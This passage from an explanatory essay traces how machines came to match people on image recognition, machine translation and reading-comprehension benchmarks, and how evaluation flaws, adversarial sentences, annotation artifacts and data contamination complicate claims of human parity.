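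Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 31,250 of the photographs. About 38 percent had more than one correct label and 4 percent had none. The original label was wrong for about one photograph in seven, including those 4 percent. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet, scored 90 percent with both the original and the new labels, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 76 percent with the original labels and 82 percent with the new ones.

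The order reversed on photographs whose single correct label differed from the original ImageNet label, where GPT-4o was right 38 percent of the time and EVA-02 27 percent. EVA-02, the specialized network, had evidently learned some of the patterns in ImageNet's labelling as well as how to recognize objects, so part of its lead on the benchmark did not come from better vision.

### Unusual views

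Photographers usually show objects upright, in their normal setting and from their most recognizable side. In 2019, Barbu and colleagues released *ObjectNet*, a set of photographs with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, in which a chair might lie on its back on a bed. Leading programs scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, according to MIT CSAIL's *Object-recognition dataset stumps the world's best vision models*.

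Part of that drop came from cluttered scenes. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, cropped each picture to the object, and accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points, still leaving a gap of at least 15 points. Rotation probably explains some of the rest. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) notes that networks do worst on objects turned 90 degrees from their usual position.

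The original 40-point gap has largely closed. The model in *Perception Encoder* scored 88.2 percent on the 113 ObjectNet categories that also occur in ImageNet, higher than its ImageNet score. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because choosing among 113 categories is easier than choosing among 1,000. On all 313 ObjectNet categories, the model scored 79.0 percent.

One possible explanation is that the models have seen more kinds of picture, not that they have become more adaptable. A training set of billions of web images already contains blurred, tilted and badly lit photographs, so older robustness tests would no longer contain anything new. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LAION-C* with six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web. One turned the picture into a mosaic by replacing each patch with a small, unrelated picture of matching color. Nineteen people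 saw each distorted picture for 2.5 seconds in a dark room and chose among 16 categories. Many models did badly, but the best matched or beat the best of these people, so more varied training data can't be the whole explanation, at least for the strongest models.

Models needed different training to recognize an object's shape from different sides. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), people and models had to identify which object differed from the others when the views varied. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect score, people scored 78.9 and a network trained on single images scored 28.5. A model built on that network, but trained on several views of each scene, scored 83.0. The single-image network was adequate by the standards of ImageNet, which doesn't test whether two views show the same shape.

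### What made the errors fall

The basic network designs were old. LeNet was already a convolutional network in 1998. The recurrent networks that Microsoft and IBM used for speech carry information along a sequence, and they took their standard form in 1997. Xiong and colleagues write that the basic structures of their system had "been well known for a long period" before they came to dominate the field. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as LeNet, and training it required ImageNet's labels and fast graphics processors.

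Labelled data explain the 2012 jump in accuracy better than they explain the progress that followed. The contest's training photographs stayed the same from 2012, yet the error rate fell from 16.4 percent to 6.7 percent in two years. IBM's improvement on an unchanged set of calls is similar evidence for speech. Russakovsky and colleagues separated the causes of progress on a related task, finding and outlining every object in a picture. The winning score on that task nearly doubled between 2013 and 2014, from 22.6 to 43.9. Extra training data typically added one to four points, while better methods added nearly six points to one team's system.

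Some of those methods were new ideas. ResNet's designers added shortcuts that carry the input of a group of layers around it and add it back at the end:

output = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F(x) is what the layers compute from it. If the layers aren't useful, training can push F(x) toward zero and the input passes through unchanged, so extra layers do little harm. This let designers go from the 19 layers of a leading 2014 entry to 152. It was an important advance in training networks, but it didn't involve any new theory of how people recognize objects.

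Learning without labels also contributed to speech recognition well before GPT-1. IBM's 2015 team ranked stronger language models, which helped the system choose between phrases that sound alike, as its most important improvement. Changing the language model alone cut the error rate from 9.3 to 8.0 percent. A good part of IBM's last gain therefore came from predicting words, though the standard description of this period as a triumph of labelled data is mostly right.

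### Reading a sudden improvement

Much of the 2012 drop in error rates came from running a 14-year-old design at a thousand times the size, though from outside the field it looked like a discovery about vision. The speed of a benchmark gain is therefore a poor measure of how much new understanding produced it. Someone who thinks human-level AI needs several conceptual breakthroughs can't use AlexNet as evidence that such breakthroughs come quickly. But the same history also counts against inferring a long wait from a lack of new concepts, because progress on two problems that had resisted decades of work came mostly from known ideas, larger machines and steady engineering.

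How widely a method works is more informative than how fast its error rate falls. Microsoft and IBM both used ResNet, a design for recognizing photographs, on telephone calls, where it helped produce their record results. That suggested researchers had found a general way to build systems that recognize patterns, which no single error rate could have shown. But each trained network was still limited to its own task. A network that could tell 120 breeds of dog apart couldn't transcribe a word, and training one of the same design to transcribe speech took nearly 2,000 hours of calls that people had already written out.

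## Machine translation: from the first demonstrations to claims of human parity

Researchers tried to automate translation decades before they could train a network to recognize a photograph. Of the abilities that machines acquired before the two milestones, translation took the longest. People also kept raising the standard for success, from a usable translation of a weather bulletin to a translation of a whole article that professionals judge to be as good as a colleague's.

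### Early promises and working systems

On January 7, 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The operator who typed them in knew no Russian. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and its designers had chosen sentences that fit both. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that machines might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

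In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach because it required knowledge of the world that no program could have. In the sentence "The box was in the pen", for example, a translator has to know that a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen to see that "pen" means a child's playpen. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and American funding largely stopped for more than a decade.

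Researchers continued to work on programs with far larger dictionaries and sets of hand-written rules. From 1977, a system called Météo translated Canadian weather bulletins from English into French. This was feasible because forecasters use few words and repeat the same phrases. Systran, a more general system, powered the free Babel Fish website from 1997. Its output was clumsy, but readers could often get the gist of a foreign page.

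In the late 1980s, Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM replaced the rules with statistics from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The program estimated P(f | e), the probability that a translator would turn the English sentence e into the French sentence f, from paired sentences. It could estimate P(e), the probability of e as a piece of English, from English text alone, so half of the formula came from learning without labels. "I have hunger" matches "J'ai faim" word for word, but "I am hungry" is so much more common that the program would choose it. Google launched a statistical translation service in 2006.

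### How to score a translation

A sentence has many good translations, so there is no answer key. BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002, gets around this by scoring overlap with a human translation, called the reference:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four words. B lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference, and otherwise equals 1. Suppose the reference is "She left her old bicycle outside the station last night."

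| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She left her old bicycle outside the library last night. | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 4/7 | 70.7 |
| Last night she left her old bike outside the station. | 9/10 | 6/9 | 3/8 | 1/7 | 42.3 |

The first output would send the owner to the wrong building, yet it scores far higher than the second, which is correct. Such scoring errors partly cancel out over thousands of sentences, and BLEU was an adequate guide to quality while machines made many gross errors.

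Human rating is the usual alternative. Raters may give each translation a score from 0 to 100. In error annotation, they mark each mistake and its severity, and a common scheme deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one. In a newer method that combines the two, raters mark the errors and then choose a score.

Human annotators also disagree with one another about translation quality. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's translation team, describes a trial in which ten annotators with degrees in English scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for a single translation had a standard deviation of about 16 points out of 100. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that on some tasks a language model agrees with human annotators as well as they agree with one another.

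Automatic scores and human ratings diverge most when all the translations are good. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic and human rankings of eight translations of each text from a 2025 contest. It used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so a random ranking scores about 0. The best of six programs trained to predict translation quality scored 0.05 for translations into Chinese and 0.09 for Russian. Language models that compared two translations at a time reached 0.23 for Chinese and 0.31 for Russian. Automatic scores remain more useful for ranking whole systems. In the 2026 contest data that *Hy-MT3* cites, a simple overlap measure called chrF scored 0.89 for agreement with people about whole systems, and the best AI judges scored 0.92. On individual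 translations, chrF scored 0.60 and the same judges scored 0.74.

### Google's neural system and Microsoft's claim

In September 2016, Yonghui Wu and colleagues at Google described a neural system that would replace the company's statistical one. One eight-layer network processed the source sentence and a second generated the translation piece by piece, using a mechanism called attention to draw on the most relevant parts of the source. Raters fluent in both languages scored translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6. From Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the neural system closed about 60 percent of the gap between the old system and human translators. From English to Spanish, it closed nearly 90 percent.

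In March 2018, Microsoft claimed to have closed the gap with human translators. Hany Hassan and colleagues tested their system on 2,001 sentences of Chinese news from a standard test set published in 2017. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time and scored the translation from 0 to 100. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations. Its best system averaged about 69, and so did new translations the team had commissioned from professionals. Hassan's team cautioned that the result might not extend to other languages or kinds of text.

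"No significant difference" is a weak criterion when there are few ratings. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, 100 ratings per side give the difference between the averages a margin of error of about 7 points, so even a clearly inferior system could pass. With 2,000 ratings per side, the margin falls to about 1.5 points. Microsoft's team had enough ratings to avoid this problem. Its critics objected instead to what the raters saw, who the raters were and where the Chinese sentences came from.

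### Why the verdict changed

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's output and the human translation. The professionals judged some pairs as isolated sentences and others as whole articles.

| Question and unit | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| More accurate, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
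| Better English, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Better English, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

On accuracy, the professionals had no clear preference when they judged single sentences, but they favored the human translation when they could read the whole article. Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence and doesn't mark tense or plural. If a sentence amounts to "went to Beijing yesterday", a rater who sees only that sentence can't tell whether "he", "she" or "they" is correct. If the whole article is about one woman, a rater who reads it can tell that the pronoun should be "she". A system that translates each sentence separately may also change a product's name from one paragraph to the next, which a rater can't notice in a single sentence.

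Antonio Toral and colleagues examined where the test's 2,001 Chinese sentences came from. Only about half were originally written in Chinese. The rest came from English news that translators had put into Chinese for the contest, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and to keep traces of the first language's word order, which makes it easier to translate back. Human translators were significantly better than the machine on the sentences first written in Chinese, but Toral's team found no significant difference on the others. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine than raters without that training, presumably because they noticed subtler errors.

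Microsoft's evaluation was sound for what it measured, and the system was a large advance. But readers want translations of articles originally written in Chinese, and human translators still did better on those.

### The yearly contests since 2024

The main public contest, run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), has adopted all three corrections. Its organizers use texts first written in the source language, keep paragraphs intact and hire professional annotators. They also group systems into clusters, so that no system significantly beats one in the top cluster.

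Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) subtitled their *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* "The LLM Era is Here ...", where LLM stands for large language model. They found human translations in the top cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs. For English to Hindi, one of the other four, the human translation was poor. The best systems were close to flawless from English to Spanish.

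Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, judge the human translators of 2024 more harshly. They used error annotations for three of that year's language pairs and ranked translations by average score, without grouping systems that were statistically tied. The human translation ranked first in five of six pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Across the three years, annotators marked at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of the human-translated passages, depending on the pair.

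The organizers chose harder texts for 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations reached the top cluster in only 6 of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 14 of 16, and it matched or beat the human translation in 10 of those. Average ratings, out of 100, differed greatly between languages.

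| Translation | Human | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

A machine score above the human one doesn't show that machines surpass the best translators. Kocmi and colleagues point out that agencies don't revise translations for the contest as thoroughly as they would a sworn document or a published novel, and that annotators may have their own stylistic preferences.

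Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recomputed the ratings from the 2026 contest for 44 systems, including their own entry, in 16 language pairs. Human translation from scratch came first overall, whether they averaged the ratings over passages or over documents. Machine output that people had corrected came eighth when averaged over passages and second when averaged over documents. The apparent reversal since 2025 is hard to interpret, because annotators rated different systems on different texts, and only six of the language pairs had any human translation. Those six included Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, the languages in which people had already been ahead of the machines in 2025.

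### Speech, stories and smaller languages

Speech was the hardest kind of text to translate in both 2024 and 2025. Most systems worked from automatic transcripts of online videos, so part of the difficulty was recognizing the words. In 2026, annotators judged translations against the videos themselves. Kanojia and colleagues found that, on the same passages, human translators scored 83.4 on speech and 83.8 on everything else, while their system scored 69.2 and 80.2. Their system sometimes used translations from weaker models, which exaggerates the drop, but stronger systems also had trouble. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with video or screenshots.

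Literature was, surprisingly, the easiest category in 2025. The English sample was two chapters of one amateur story from a fan fiction site, and the Japanese sample was two short stories from 1938 and 1942. Raters judged whether translations were accurate and natural, but publishers expect more than that from literary translators, so the result is weak evidence of how well machines translate novels or poetry.

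Scores are lowest and least trustworthy for small languages and dialects. The Maasai translations were largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead. Even the human translation scored below 10, so that language pair can't show whether machines had matched competent translators. In Egyptian Arabic, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic measures, but human annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100, compared with 78.5 for the human translation. Kocmi and colleagues observe that systems tended to write the formal Arabic used across the region instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that automatic measures would probably not detect. Kanojia and colleagues found the same weakness when they used automatic scores to pick the best of several machine translations. For 54 of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, the selected translation was in another language, usually fluent Russian.

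By late 2026, the leading models had evidently improved on many smaller languages, though much of the evidence comes from AI judges. *Hy-MT3* reports scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol under two judging methods. The model scored 95 and 92 for translation between English and 31 other widely used languages, and 92 and 72 for translation between Mandarin and each of Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese. The gap between large and small languages therefore seems to have almost disappeared under the first method but to be still wide under the second.

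### Errors that people notice

An average rating near 90 can hide the occasional mistake that makes a reader stop trusting a translation. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,456 such cases from more than 300 contributors. Each contributor supplied a text, a correct translation and rules that any good translation must satisfy. The organizers accepted a text only if at most two of up to ten leading systems passed.

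To translate "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech, a system must infer from the record that the nurses are men, because Czech has different words for male and female nurses. Bar-Hillel's pen example requires the same kind of inference. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated the nurses as women.

On a selected set of 911 texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 40 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol about a third. Human translations almost always passed, but only because the organizers required it. In a fairer check, 22 people fluent in the languages rated a sample of the translations. Before seeing the rules, they gave the human translations 81 out of 100 and Gemini's 77. After reading the rules, they gave the human translations 91 and Gemini's 68. Contributors looked for failures, so the benchmark doesn't measure everyday quality. Newer models may also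 do better on it.

When Zouhar and colleagues also showed the language models the rules before translation, the average pass rate rose from 7 to 90 percent. Some rules gave away the answer, for example by explaining what an ambiguous word meant. When the models had to write their own rules first, their pass rate was only 13 percent. They could usually produce the right words, but they often failed to identify what made the sentence difficult.

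### How long translation took

Counting from the 1954 demonstration, the time needed depends almost entirely on what "reached" means.

| Definition of "reached" | Date | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Usable translations in one narrow field (weather bulletins) | 1977 | 23 |
| Free translation of general text, good enough for the gist | 1997 | 43 |
| No significant difference from people on single sentences of Chinese news | 2018 | 64 |
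| As good as professionals on whole documents, in some language pairs | By 2024 | 70 |
| The same, in most of the pairs tested | 2025 | 71 |
| The same, in every pair tested | Not by 2025 | More than 71 |
| As reliable as a careful person on difficult sentences | Not by September 2026 | More than 72 |

The date of the translation milestone varies by about half a century depending on how the milestone is defined, far more than the ten-month difference that the choice of human baseline made for the Switchboard telephone calls. A forecast that machines will "translate as well as people" is therefore almost impossible to check unless it specifies the languages, the kind of text and the judges.

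Neural machine translation advanced much faster than the field's seventy-year history would suggest. Researchers built the first competitive neural systems around 2014, and ten years later such systems matched professionals in several languages. Researchers had spent most of the earlier decades on rule-based and statistical methods, which improved steadily but never came close to professional quality. Someone extrapolating from that progress in 2010 would have expected machines to take much longer to match professionals.

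## Reading comprehension: scores, exams and tests for shortcuts

Translation took machines about seventy years, but they beat the human score on the best-known reading test nineteen months after its release. Researchers then published harder tests, and machines beat the human score on those just as quickly. Experiments from the same years also showed that systems could answer many questions correctly without understanding the text, and sometimes without seeing half of it.

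### A question from SQuAD

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. One paragraph describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity", and the question is what causes precipitation to fall. To answer "gravity", a system has to work out that "under" indicates a cause here, not a position. Every answer is a phrase copied from the paragraph, so a program can grade it.

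Online workers wrote the questions, spending about four minutes on each paragraph. The researchers asked them to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting. In a sample of 192 questions, about a third used a synonym for a word in the paragraph and 64 percent changed the grammar of the sentence. Only 14 percent required combining information from several sentences.

SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the share of answers that are identical to one on record. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words:

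F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the system's words that are in the recorded answer, and recall is the share of the recorded answer's words that the system gave. Suppose the recorded answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough". The scoring program ignores "the", so precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/4. F1 is therefore 0.67, while exact match is 0.

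For the human baseline, at least two more workers answered each test question, at a suggested pace of 24 seconds per question. Rajpurkar's team marked the second answer to each question against the others, which gave human scores of 77.0 percent for exact match and 86.8 for F1, or 82.3 and 91.2 on the revised version that became the standard. People lost most of their marks through differences like the one over the monsoon trough. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) gives another example, in which one person named Edinburgh as the home of the Scottish Parliament and two others named the Parliament building. The human score therefore partly measures how often people happen to select the same words.

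*NewsQA* (2016), using a different method, reports a human F1 of only 80.7 on SQuAD, well below the official figure. If 80.7 is right, machines had passed people by January 2017, rather than in September 2018 as the official figure implies.

### The announcements of January 2018

Rajpurkar's team started with a simple system that used hand-designed features and scored 40 percent for exact match. On January 3, 2018, a neural system from Microsoft reached 82.65, just above the human score of 82.30, and two days later one from Alibaba reached 82.44. On a test of about 9,500 questions, these were leads of 33 and 13 questions. Both systems were still behind people on F1, according to Stanford University's leaderboard.

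Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension* quotes the company's chief language scientist on the moment when "machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Fortune ran a Bloomberg report under the headline *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). In Microsoft's more careful announcement, Ming Zhou, who helped run the laboratory, noted that people were still much better at grasping the complexity and nuance of language.

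Full Fact's objections were well founded. The language researcher Yoav Goldberg explained that SQuAD's creators had measured human performance to check the quality of the questions, not to find out how well people read. The workers they tested earned about six cents per answer and had little reason to read a paragraph twice. One of the creators said that even elementary school reading exercises were harder than SQuAD.

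### Harder replacements

In the original SQuAD, the paragraph always contained the answer, so a system only had to pick the most likely phrase. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, removed this guarantee with SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph seems to answer but doesn't. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, then the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A worker asked for the treaty's name, which the paragraph doesn't give, and a careless reader will answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act". The best system tested had an F1 of 85.8 on the original questions but only 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5 and a program that never answered would have scored 48.9.

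GLUE, the collection of nine tasks on which GPT-1 and BERT had set records, lasted little longer. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) gave online workers short instructions and 20 examples per task. The workers averaged 87.1, while the best system at the time scored 83.9. Six weeks later, another system had reached 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). GLUE also included sentence pairs that experts had written to test particular points of logic and grammar. On those, people scored 0.80 out of 1 and systems scored 0.42, still failing at things such as the logic of "or".

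Wang's team built SuperGLUE from tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but BERT could not yet do well. In one item, the test-taker reads that someone's body cast a shadow over the grass and must choose the cause from "The sun was rising" and "The grass was cut". *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that on December 29, 2020, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE, passing the human average of 89.8.

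| Benchmark | Released | Early system | People | Machines passed people | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, exact match | June 2016 | 40.4 | 82.3 | January 2018 | 19 |
| SQuAD, F1 | June 2016 | 51.0 | 91.2 | September 2018 | 27 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | By July 2019 | 15 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | June 2018 | 66.3 | 89.5 | March 2019 | 9 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 69.0 | 89.8 | December 2020 | 19 |

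Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader has to work out what a word like "it" refers to, stayed difficult for longer, and then scores rose suddenly. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), no system did much better than chance in 2016, and in 2018 systems based on BERT still did no better than always giving the more common answer. Accuracy reached 72.5 percent in May 2019 and 90.1 percent that November.

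Two of the challenge's designers helped write this history, and they concluded that solving the schemas doesn't show common sense, let alone intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that a contest would attract engineers with clever tricks for one narrow kind of sentence, and that nobody would take up the larger problem of understanding. The systems that reached 90 percent had indeed trained on large numbers of similar pronoun problems. But GPT-2 had scored 70.7 percent without any such training, so progress on the schemas, unlike progress in chess, didn't come only from systems specialized for the task.

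### One extra sentence

Months before the announcements about SQuAD, Jia and Liang (2017) tested whether systems read the paragraph or just looked for words that matched the question. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, they added a sentence that resembled the question but did not change the answer.

One of their paragraphs is about old quarterbacks. It explains that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. Their procedure has four steps:

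1. A program changes the names and numbers in the question, so that it is about something else. Here "38" becomes "37", and "Super Bowl XXXIII" becomes "Champ Bowl XXXIV".
2. It picks a false answer of the right type from a fixed list. For a person, this is "Jeff Dean".
3. It turns the changed question and the false answer into a statement.
4. Online workers correct the English, and others throw out any sentence that is ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer.

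The resulting sentence, added to the end of the paragraph, was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A human reader would see that this doesn't change Elway's age, but a leading system changed its answer from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean".

Across 16 published systems, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. That figure somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the procedure tried up to five versions of the added sentence on each system and kept the most damaging one. With one version picked at random, the systems averaged about 47, a loss of 29 points, while people lost 3. In the four systems Jia and Liang studied most closely, nearly all the new mistakes were phrases taken from the added sentence. The systems were also more likely to still answer correctly when the question repeated a phrase of several words from the original paragraph, which suggests that they relied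 heavily on matching words.

Retraining didn't fix this. Jia and Liang retrained one system on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score on such paragraphs rose from 35 to 70. When they moved the added sentence to the beginning and used different false answers, the score dropped to 39. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the false answers used in training, such as "Jeff Dean".

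### Answers without the premise

Another task, natural language inference, uses pairs of sentences. Given a first sentence, the premise, a system must decide whether a second one, the hypothesis, is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. In the main datasets, workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. When the premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock, a worker wrote these:

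| Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|
| There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Definitely true |
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Possibly true |
| A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Definitely false |

Workers who have to write hundreds of these sentences develop habits. For a false sentence, it's easy to add "not" or "nobody", or to write that someone is sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. For one that might be true, they add a motive that the premise doesn't mention. For a true one, they replace "dog" with "animal" or loosen an exact number with "at least".

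Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple program on the hypotheses alone. It chose the correct label 67 percent of the time on one dataset and about 53 percent on another, where always giving the most common label would score about 35 percent. The program had no premises to compare the hypotheses with, so it must have learned the workers' writing habits. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), a second team independently found the same weakness and argued that an inference test should depend on both sentences.

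Gururangan's team then divided the test items into those their program had got right and those it had got wrong. The best full system, which also saw the premise, scored 93 percent on the first group and 73 percent on the second. Much of its success evidently came from the same giveaway words. But 73 percent is a good result on items where these words tend to suggest the wrong answer, so the system must also have made real use of the premise.

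Removing the giveaways from the data is difficult. If a researcher deletes every false hypothesis that contains "no", then "no" becomes a sign that a hypothesis is true or possible. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a model trained on the hypotheses alone to steer the main model away from these giveaways during training.

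### Unfair comparisons with people

A system can also appear superhuman because the human score is too low. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined the human baselines for SQuAD and SuperGLUE. By then, leading systems outscored people on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks.

On most of these tasks, systems answered the whole test, while people answered only 100 items. If people get 89 of 100 items right, chance alone could shift their score by about six points in either direction. The average over all the tasks varies less by chance, but DeBERTa's lead of 0.1 was still far too small to be meaningful. On some tasks, the human score was a majority vote among several workers, which removes individual slips, and on one it was a plain average. Workers' pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and machines had a clear lead on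 the task that paid least.

Some of the recorded answers were wrong. According to one SuperGLUE passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the recorded answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true". A system trained on thousands of items from the same source may have learned a pattern in the mistakes, and so be marked right where a careful reader is marked wrong.

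The record-holders beat people at reading tests, but they were specialists, fine-tuned on labelled examples of each task, and could do little else. ChatGPT could do many things but didn't beat people at these tests. In early 2023, without that fine-tuning, it scored 64.6 on judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where people scored 80.0 and the specialists about 77. On choosing causes and effects, as in the item about the shadow, it scored 58, not far above the 50 that guessing would give.

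### Whether the objection still applies

The leading models of 2026 don't depend on one dataset's labelled questions, so they have had much less opportunity to learn the habits of one group of workers. They also score high on the old tests. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) examined the benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used for their models. Scores on most of the reading tests were above 80 percent, and none of the three companies had adopted a new reading test after 2023. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing.

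Extra sentences could still mislead the models of 2024. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 percent for the weakest model and by about 17 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. A careful reader should lose far less than 17 points, but the smaller drop suggests that better models are harder to distract, and o1-preview is now more than two years old.

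Matching words also still helped models in 2025, at least in long texts. For a test called NoLiMa, Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid one relevant fact in a long document and asked about it in different words. The document might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. A model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, because the question shares no keywords with the relevant sentence. GPT-4o answered 99 percent of these questions correctly in short texts. At 32,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, it answered 70 percent correctly, and 11 of the 13 models tested scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts.

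Models have since become much better at finding things in long texts. OpenAI's version of the MRCR test, released in 2025, uses conversations of up to a million tokens that contain eight nearly identical requests. The model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 18.5 percent, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released less than five months later, scored 76 percent. The test measures retrieval more than comprehension, since a model can succeed without drawing any conclusion from what it finds.

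The more serious doubt about current scores is contamination: test items may have been in the training data. Developers pretrain on much of the public web, where people have posted and discussed many of the old tests. *SQuAD*'s paragraphs come from Wikipedia. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about a hundred critiques of benchmarks, which describe problems including contamination, poor documentation and deliberate gaming of results. More than half of the critiques date from 2023 or later.

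*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tries to measure the effect of contamination on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Of 513 questions sampled, 13.8 percent were contaminated, and the study estimates that this raised scores by 3 to 5 points, depending on the field. It also tested six models on 100 questions reworded to refer to things indirectly. Their scores fell by 7 points on average, and by nearly 20 in law and ethics. Some of that loss may have nothing to do with memory, since indirect wording can make a question harder for anyone. A model that drops from 85 percent to 78 is also still far above the 25 percent it would get by guessing. On this evidence, contamination inflates scores but can't account for most of a model's score.

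Researchers can study memorization more directly by planting test items in the training text. *Hubble* (2025) trained models on planted items from WinoGrande, a large collection of sentences in the style of Winograd schemas, each with a twin in which a small change reverses the answer. Training on one sentence of a pair didn't teach the models to answer the other. A contaminated model might thus answer correctly when the trophy is too big without getting any better at answering when the suitcase is too small. Twins are therefore a good check on contamination, as long as only one of each pair has leaked.

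Memorized answers aren't the only reason models do worse on new wording. *WinoWhat* (2025) rephrased WinoGrande sentences without changing their meaning, and accuracy almost always fell, even on a test set that wasn't in the models' pretraining data. The models tested are old now, but their scores evidently depended partly on how a sentence was phrased, a milder form of the problem Jia and Liang described.

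### From school science to olympiad chemistry

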